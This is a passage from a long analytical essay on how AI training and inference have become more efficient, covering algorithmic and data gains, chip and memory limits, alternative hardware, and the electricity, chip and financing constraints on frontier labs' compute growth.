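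His total also leaves out changes that made long texts practical to process, such as attention heads that share keys and values. He thinks these were very important but has no number for them. Mixtures of experts may also deserve more credit. Forethought cites two studies in which their advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute. One estimates it at 7× for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× for only 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but either would be a sizeable gain from an architectural change that doesn't alter attention.

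The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a more direct measurement. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter network, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia chips. The data are fixed, so they can win only by improving the network, the training method or the code. Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, compared the records with the original GPT-2 and found that efficiency had improved by about 1.6 times a year since 2019. Most of the gains since the contest began in 2024 came from needing fewer operations, with architectural tweaks the largest category. The 1.6× figure may be too high for larger models, because some of the tricks probably work only at that size. It may also be too low, because a contest at one small size can't reveal gains that depend on scale.

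### The case for data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that researchers have credited algorithms with progress that came from training data. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He writes that their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are much closer to what people test models on.

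AI labs spend heavily on data, which suggests they think it matters. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI labs. But he did not measure how much data contributed to progress, and he described his evidence as "theoretically just vibes". He suggested training old and new architectures on old and new data to see where the gains come from.

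A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran almost exactly that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo 2, with public text collections from the same years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0×, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7×.

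This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, although it covers a narrower question than the title suggests. Every recipe in the experiment is a transformer, so the largest architectural gain came before the starting point. The gains also overlap, as they did in the ablations. If they multiplied, the two changes together would be worth 44×, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

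The result could differ at larger scale. Careful filtering helps small networks a lot because they have little capacity, while a much larger network may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. That would make data less important at the frontier. Many improvements to the network are also more valuable there because they stop very large training runs from breaking down, which was rarely a problem in Patel and Han's small runs. Both effects suggest that 12.0 to 3.7 overstates data's advantage in large models.

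Gundlach objects instead that better text may explain only part of the gain. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion training tokens, where the original probably used about 100 billion. But Karpathy went through a larger dataset once, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a small dataset many times over. Gundlach suspects that better quality at a fixed dataset size brought only a two- to fourfold gain, and that the rest came from using data more sensibly.

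That objection applies less to Patel and Han. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens. Their 2019 dataset had about 9 billion, so their networks could have learned from it without much repetition. Most of the twelvefold gain therefore probably came from better text, at least on tests of this kind.

### One model, six hundred times cheaper

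Hardware has a larger role in making an existing ability cheaper, because the growth in budgets no longer counts. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy's program nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
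| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Code that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The factors are guesses that he chose to fit the total. For an earlier replication, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024, Gundlach attributes more than half of the cost reduction to hardware. Gundlach compared machine rental prices and found that computation had become about ten times cheaper in five years. Using fewer operations cut the cost by another factor of three, and using the chips better cut it by a factor of a little over two. The shares are uncertain, but in both breakdowns chips account for much more than the 10% to 15% they contributed to the growth of the largest models.

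### Why the yearly estimates disagree

In February 2026 Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 study, raised his estimate of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability is falling. Writing for Epoch AI, he guessed that it now falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and said his guess might change from day to day.

Aaron Scher (2025) found even faster rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he measured how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen. The median across score levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Individual levels ranged from 2× to nearly 30,000×, so no single figure from this method is very reliable. Scher's overall guess was 20× a year.

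| Estimate | Saving per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2× | Changes to architecture and training as compute grew, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach | 1.6× | A GPT-2-sized network on fixed data |
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | Training recipes and data for small transformers, 2019–2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | All training, including reasoning |
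| Scher | 16× to 60× | Least compute to reach a benchmark score, 2023–2025 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each method counts. The low estimates use small networks and leave out reinforcement learning. The high ones use benchmark scores, which improve when a company trains on material that resembles the tests, even if the model's loss on ordinary text hardly changes.

Distillation raises the high estimates further because the teacher model's compute usually isn't counted. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute, an apparent reduction of more than thirtyfold. Scher measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing ability, and warns that this differs from how quickly better methods advance the frontier.

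The same distinction applies to prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year, through competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Byrnes thinks running costs have fallen mainly because companies distil large models into small ones.

Observational studies have another problem, which Ho acknowledges in his own work. The 2024 model assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also had the best methods, the model's estimates of how much each contributed could easily be wrong. Parker Whitfill has calculated that progress may have been up to nine times slower than the study found.

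Company insiders see more than any of these researchers, but they may count progress differently. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects some double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, its chips go from running at 60% of their maximum speed to 40%, and its engineers bring them back to 60%. The engineers could fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but adding it to an estimate that already assumes the new chips run at 60% would count it twice.

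For architecture alone, the lower estimates are more convincing. A rate of 10× a year is plausible only if it includes everything that raises test scores. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out at the end of 2024, almost six years after GPT-2, and at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that differences in design could explain so large a gain. He thinks data explain more of it, but he isn't sure that even design and data together would account for all of it.

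### Reasoning models

The clearest recent breakthrough came from the training that produced o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 2024. Ho and Arden Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how much extra pre-training would have had the same effect. It fits a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, uses the curve to find the compute needed to match o1's score, and divides that by the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

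On a test of advanced science questions, the gain was about 9×. Gains were also around 10× on other tests and in a similar comparison between two Claude models, although the values for Claude ranged from 1× to 100×. The added training probably raised total training compute by less than 20%. It required no new architecture or chip.

About half of the gain, or roughly threefold, remained when the Claude model answered without extended thinking. The other half came from letting it think for longer, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long. That part moves compute from training to use instead of saving it. The benefit also varied by subject. It was large in mathematics, but about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement.

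Later data fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its general index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's follow-up analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, finds the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers. An index from a coding test with an unusual format showed no acceleration.

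Ho and Berg thought reasoning might have been a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on these tests. That was reasonable when the best estimate of the transformer's gain was 7.2×, but it looks less likely now that Gundlach and colleagues have attributed a gain of 846×, before the Chinchilla correction, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers at 2025 levels of compute. The benefit of reasoning may also depend on scale, as Forethought suspects, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Nobody has yet measured how that benefit grows with compute.

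### What the record offers each side

The precedent for gains from a new architecture is stronger than the 2024 study suggested. One architectural change may have made training thousands of times more efficient, far more than any other measured improvement. But Gundlach and colleagues found no other architectural change that clearly raised k, and the best-supported candidate, mixtures of experts, is a change within the transformer.

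Most of that gain also depended on the scale of computation. On a logarithmic scale, less than a fifth of the transformer's estimated advantage at 10²³ FLOP was present at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Researchers who ran only small experiments would have seen a useful improvement but had little reason to expect a much larger one. It is fair to credit more compute with part of the gain, though this came mostly from larger budgets and only to a small extent from better chips.

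Progress since 2019 fits the third position best. The transformer remained in use, and in the one direct test, better data helped more than better recipes. A new stage of training for reasoning brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks.

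## How much more efficient can AI hardware become?

Spending on AI can't keep growing as fast as it has, so better chips may have to supply a larger share of future growth in compute. Chips have steadily improved in performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips that companies bought in early 2023 could do about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second for each dollar of purchase price, and by the end of 2025 the figure was 1.4 × 10¹². (Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers they use, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise the figure.) The 49% yearly trend mentioned earlier comes from these data, is adjusted for inflation, and has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

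Energy efficiency has risen at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that it doubles every two years. NVIDIA's H100 chip reached up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule and Meta's MTIA up to 2.1 × 10¹², both on 16-bit numbers.

Chips are still getting faster. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system trains models up to twice as fast per GPU as its predecessor, GB300, according to Koparkar (2026) in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. Its energy efficiency may not have doubled, though. In a separate test, Vera Rubin drew about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU and GB300 about 1.25, although GB300 was under a much lighter load.

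A chip's price also includes its maker's profit, which competition can reduce without any advance in engineering. On one test with AI agents, Amazon's Trainium3 was only 4% ahead of Nvidia's GB300 but delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026).

These hardware gains are much slower than the fall in the price of AI. Roodman and Bye (2026) find in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold each year, six times faster than the price of compute. If "six times" compares rates on a logarithmic scale, the price of compute falls about 1.5-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's trend. Cheaper compute would then explain about a sixth of the fall in the price of AI.

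### Which gains can continue?

The speed of AI chips at 16-bit precision has grown by 36% a year. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes this growth to more transistors, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. Lower precision, faster memory and better links between chips have brought further gains.

| Source of gain | Example | Can it continue? |
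|---|---|---|
| More and smaller transistors | 16-bit speed per chip up 36% a year, partly from design | Yes, with increasing difficulty |
| Lower precision | From 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | Two more halvings at most |
| Matrix units | About 5× over ordinary circuits | The main gain comes only once |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 to 8 terabytes per second, H100 to B200 | Yes, but fast memory is getting dearer |
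| Links between chips | From 8 to 72 closely connected GPUs | Yes, until other delays dominate |

Much of the recent gain in GPU speed has come from lower-precision arithmetic. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The B300, the GPU in a GB300 system, can do 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. That is nearly 14 times as many. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed. If going from 8 bits to 4 doubles it again, lower precision accounts for 4× of the gain and everything else for 3.4×, which makes precision just over half of the total on a logarithmic scale.

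The number of bits can't keep halving for long. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, a 2-bit number has four and a 1-bit number has two. Two more halvings, from 4 bits to 1, would give at most another fourfold gain in arithmetic, and probably less in practice, because coarser numbers introduce rounding errors. Chips limit these errors by storing a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers, but the scale factors take up some of the memory saved. Attention has a little more room for reduction. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes a typical set-up with weights (the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs) in 4 bits and attention still in 8.

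Matrix units brought another large gain that is hard to repeat. These circuits, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction, so the chip spends less time and energy scheduling each operation. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports a tenfold gain from moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. If halving the precision accounts for a factor of 2, the matrix units account for a factor of about 5. A chip that already does nearly all its multiplications in matrix units can't get that gain again.

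### Why generating text often depends on memory

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases in how a model handles a request. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each number that the chip reads from memory. In the second, called decoding, it produces one token at a time and has to read its weights again for each one.

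Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters runs on a single H100 in 8-bit precision. Its weights take up 70 gigabytes, and the chip's memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes per second. For one user, the maximum speed is

3,350 GB per second / 70 GB per token ≈ 48 tokens per second

The chip's arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 tokens per second, since each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, and the chip can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. They are idle more than 99% of the time while data arrives from memory, so a chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would be no faster.

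The usual remedy is batching, or serving many users with each reading of the weights. In this example, it would take about 300 users to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. But each user also needs a KV cache. At a third of a megabyte per token, as in the hypothetical 80-layer model described earlier, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up 3.3 gigabytes. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights leave only about 10 of those free, which is enough for three users with conversations of that length.

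Real services spread a model over many chips. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs (the generation after the H100). In 4-bit precision, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's combined memory bandwidth is 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. If that were the only delay, each user could receive about 1,150 tokens per second.

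Measured systems are much slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs and found that they achieved only 30% of the advertised bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds on each step to communication, scheduling and other overheads. A step would then take about 8 milliseconds, which limits a user to roughly 125 tokens per second. Most of that time is overhead rather than reading memory, so more bandwidth alone would not help much at this load. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPU memory bandwidth increases two- to threefold each generation, but memory latency, the wait before any data arrive, has not improved.

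With enough users, arithmetic becomes the limit again. Epoch AI estimates that this happens at about 870 simultaneous users per rack for 8,000-token prompts and about 130 for 25,000-token prompts. Both estimates include the work of processing the prompts.

Software can also produce more tokens each time the chip reads the model's weights. In multi-token prediction, the system proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them in a single pass. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that this cut the cost on GB300 from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at 150 tokens per second per user, a 21-fold reduction on the same chips. Ordinary use would save less, because 150 tokens per second is a demanding speed. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of method increases total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times.

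### Can memory keep up?

From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Ma and Patterson expect this gap to keep growing. But from the H100 to the B200, bandwidth rose 2.4 times, about as fast as arithmetic at equal precision. Epoch AI finds that the total bandwidth of all installed AI chips is growing 4.1-fold a year and their total compute 3.4-fold. Chip makers evidently responded to the bandwidth bottleneck once language models became their main market.

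They did so with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, and so did its price per unit of bandwidth, as taller stacks became harder to make. Ordinary memory became much cheaper between 2022 and 2025, before a surge in demand in 2026 raised all memory prices. The capacity of the chips inside the stacks is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple in three to six years, but the current fourfold increase will take more than ten.

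Ma and Patterson propose four ways forward:

- Flash memory, the type in phones and solid-state drives, could be stacked like HBM. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, where an HBM stack of the same bandwidth holds 48. It is slow to start each read and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit fixed weights better than KV caches.
- Small processors could sit close to the memory, on separate chips, and provide two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt.
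- Memory could go directly on top of processors, or the reverse. The simplest version leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power two- to threefold. Heat is the main obstacle.
- Networks could pass small messages between chips with less delay, even if they carried less data overall.

None of the four requires new physics. They also don't increase the number of operations a chip can do, so benchmarks based on FLOP/s would not measure most of the benefit.

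### Why 4.6× and 2.6× can both be right

This already affects estimates of how fast hardware is improving. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published on November 18, Li combined the index with data on chip sales and estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

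Companies also bought more chips, which raised both figures equally. Dividing one by the other leaves a 1.8-fold gain in agent capacity per unit of arithmetic.

Agents put unusual demands on memory because they work through long tasks and keep rereading what they have done. SemiAnalysis explains that agents' KV caches can overflow the fast memory, and software must then move them to slower storage and back. A modest increase in memory can make much more room for these caches. The B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, and the B300 has 268 usable gigabytes. If a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes on each chip, the B300 has 168 gigabytes left for caches, more than double the B200's 80.

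In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the B300 handled more agent work than the B200 because it has more memory, but the two chips performed about the same per dollar of total ownership cost. Li's 4.6× measures how much work the world's chips can do, so it doesn't show that the work became cheaper at that rate.

Faster links between chips matter because mixture-of-experts models send tokens from chip to chip to reach the right expert. An H100 has fast connections to seven other GPUs, at 450 gigabytes per second. In a GB200 rack, 72 GPUs share a network at twice that speed. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* credits this network for much of the Blackwell racks' advantage over H100s, which was as much as 100-fold. Arithmetic speed alone increased at most about sevenfold, with each chip using its lowest precision.

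Such large ratios tend to appear when the older system is close to its limit. Koparkar reports that Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as many tokens per watt as GB300 when running the model Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. To meet that minimum, the GB300 system served 48 requests on 48 GPUs, while Vera Rubin served 1,024 on 32. At a lower required speed, GB300 could have served more users each time it read the weights, and the gap would probably have been smaller. The twofold gain in training is a better guide to how much the chips themselves improved.

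### The physical limits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, or 250 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. Part of the gap is unavoidable because each operation erases many bits. If each operation erased 1,000 bits (a figure chosen for illustration), the chip would still use 250,000 times the minimum. The minimum applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a competitive processor that works this way.

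Today's chip technology, CMOS, will run into other limits much sooner. To send a signal, a chip charges a wire to a voltage V and then discharges it, which uses CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance. A millimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of around 0.2 picofarads, so sending one signal over that distance at 0.7 volts takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 30 million times Landauer's bound.

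Halving the voltage would cut this energy fourfold, but transistors would then leak more. At room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. A chip with a very low voltage therefore can't switch its transistors fully off without making them slow when on.

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the energy used by switching, wires and leakage in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). They estimated a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than chips at the time. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes about 16 years, so the trend could last until about 2039.

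How much more efficient AI hardware can become depends on the starting point. A B300 running at its top 4-bit speed on 1.25 kilowatts would do about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That leaves room for a gain of over 400-fold, enough for 18 more years of improvement. CMOS could still improve a lot, but the last part of that improvement would probably be slow and expensive.

Moving data may limit efficiency more than arithmetic does. Ma and Patterson list an HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second on 40 watts, or about 24 picojoules per byte. Reading a 4-bit weight therefore takes about 12 picojoules, while the two operations that use it take about 0.2 picojoules on the B300. For a single user, eliminating the arithmetic energy entirely would save less than 2% of the combined total. When hundreds of users share each read, arithmetic becomes a significant share of the energy.

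### Hardware that works differently

Some companies hope for a larger gain by giving up the general-purpose GPU. The smallest departure is a chip that runs only transformers. In June 2024 the start-up Etched announced such a chip, Sohu, and claimed that eight would run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 500,000 tokens per second. That requires at least 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ per chip. The B200 has the same peak speed in 4-bit precision and is not limited to transformers. Sohu's claimed speed was impressive compared with an H100's, but the next generation of general-purpose GPUs closed most of the gap.

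A chip like this saves space by leaving out circuits that transformers don't need. That helps with prefill and large batches, but it doesn't reduce the memory traffic that limits speed for a single user.

Cerebras and Groq tried to solve the memory problem by filling very large chips with SRAM, a fast kind of memory built into the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external memory. IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip with a layout inspired by the brain, has the same weakness. In 2024, IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 of these chips in under a millisecond per token. But each chip has only about 0.2 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model in 4-bit precision would need more than 2,000 of them.

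Analog computers use a physical process to calculate. In an optical system from the University of California, Los Angeles, a digital encoder prepares a pattern and light turns it into an image. *Sustainable Generative AI* reports tests of the system on handwritten digits, fashion items, butterflies, faces and pictures in the style of Van Gogh. The results were comparable to those of current digital models by standard measures of image quality. The researchers ran optical experiments as well as simulations, so the evidence is stronger than simulations alone would provide. But generating simple images is very different from running a language model, which has to handle exact words and long documents.

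Unconventional AI, a start-up with $475 million in funding, released two models under the name Un-0 in June 2026. They are based on the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how linked oscillators, such as pendulums or electrical circuits, fall into step. Each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ, its position in its cycle, and the phases change according to

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to oscillator j. The system starts with random phases and lets them evolve, and a decoder then turns the final phases into an image.

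Unconventional AI's *Un-0* describes one model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, and another trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. The tests measured image quality. They did not measure the energy use of an oscillator chip because no such chip exists yet, according to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model*. The oscillators were simulated on ordinary computers, and the thousandfold saving in power is a projection by the company's founder, Naveen Rao.

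The projection would be easier to assess if it covered the whole system. Suppose the decoder and memory use 10% of the energy, and oscillators cut the other 90% a thousandfold. Total energy use would fall slightly less than tenfold. Un-0 shows that oscillator equations can generate small images, which was not obvious in advance, but it is very weak evidence about how much energy a large language model would need on such hardware.

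### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) introduced the term for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had the essential methods by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at the large parallel multiplications those methods need. In 2012, a team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs, chips originally developed for video games.

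The transformer also happened to suit the available hardware. To keep an H100 busy in 8-bit precision, a program has to use each weight for about 300 tokens every time it reads that weight from memory. During training, a transformer can process that many tokens from a single text at once. An LSTM processes each text one token at a time, so it needs about 300 texts in parallel.

But luck with hardware can't fully explain the transformer's success. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer to be 26 times as efficient as the LSTM by counting operations rather than hours, so a chip's idle time didn't affect the result. GPUs helped the transformer mainly by letting researchers train it at sizes where its advantage became large.

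Chip makers then adapted their hardware to the transformer. NVIDIA's chips now include a component called the Transformer Engine. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* describes software that sends each request to the GPU that already holds its KV cache, and programs that combine the steps of a mixture of experts into one. Much of this work would be useless for a model without attention or experts.

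The arithmetic circuits in current chips can run any architecture that consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, including hybrids and many recurrent designs. Text diffusion may fit these chips even better than ordinary transformers do, because it works on many tokens at once and mainly needs more arithmetic, which Ma and Patterson call "relatively easy to deliver". An architecture with irregular connections, or one that changes its weights after every token, would be a much worse fit.

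The transformer's original advantage is also weaker when it generates text, because it produces one token at a time, like an LSTM, and also has to read a growing KV cache. As companies use more of their chips to run models, this memory bottleneck gives them a reason to look for architectures with smaller caches. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that AI agents will need a wider variety of chips, because the right balance of arithmetic and memory depends on the task and the model architecture.

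Software may give the transformer a bigger advantage than chips do. A program called TileRT, which prepares the whole decoding process for one model in advance, reached 500 tokens per second per user on a single B200 server. SemiAnalysis found this about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running ordinary software. A new architecture starts without that kind of tuning. If it needed half as many operations as a transformer but ran at a third of the efficiency, it would take 50% longer to do the same work, and a lab could easily reject it. If it needed a tenth as many operations, it would still be more than three times as fast, so current hardware and software are more likely to hide a moderate improvement than a breakthrough.

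## Could a shortage of compute force a change of method?

No matter how efficient chips become, a lab can still run out of chips, electricity or money. Some people think such a shortage would push researchers towards new methods.

The leading labs' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A lab can sustain this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15% to 20% of the working total at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip makers,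 builders and power companies could add capacity.

### Checking a forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030. For comparison, GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
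| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays within a training run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible. It expected electricity to become the limit first and chips second.

In 2024, the bottlenecks in making AI chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Even so, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter.

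The 2024 forecast allowed for one training run in 2030 on the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Chip makers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would pass 300 million in 2028. A lab with a third of them would then have the forecast's 100 million about two years early.

Demand has grown even faster. The price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were still not buying enough compute to meet demand, though they planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year. In its forecast, Epoch AI expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to ease as manufacturers expanded, but gave no separate date for this. Memory prices rose again in 2026, so the shortage has not eased yet.

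### Electricity and construction time

The forecast for electricity was too low. It had the capacity of US AI data centres growing 47% a year, from 3 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later estimated 5 GW, which is consistent with that growth. But at that rate, capacity would reach only 9.5 GW at the end of 2026, and some outside forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW each by then. Even if some of that is abroad, the two companies would have about as much capacity as the forecast had for the whole country.

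Forecasters still expect problems with power supply around 2030. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power plant in the United States, can produce 6.8 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, according to an announcement that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

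Companies can add power only slowly. The most recent US power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build, and Epoch AI allowed three to five years for a rapid expansion of gas or solar power. A large station ordered in 2027 would probably not be finished by 2030. Installing chips in a finished building takes a few weeks to three months.

Labs therefore look for sites that already have power. Anthropic has spread its new data centres over five sites so that several developers can build at once. It has also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Renting lets one lab avoid the wait, but it doesn't increase the world's supply of compute.

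### Money

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's November 2 securities filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported that month. That is 22 years of spending at the current rate, so the company is counting on much more growth.

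These trends can't last long. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If both companies stayed on trend, they would together be spending about $1.1 trillion a year by late 2028, more than the whole world is investing in AI chips and data centres in 2026.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, most of the lenders were relying on other companies' credit as well as Anthropic's. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt, and Google partly guaranteed the rent on the data centres. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest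 instead of 5.75%. The deals are good evidence that labs can borrow tens of billions, but weaker evidence that they could borrow ten times as much, because the guarantors' own credit is limited.

The leading labs would find it harder to keep their compute growing fourfold a year once they use most of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that worldwide investment would then have to more than double annually, even with better chips. If it started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. That would be possible only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

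### What slower growth would do
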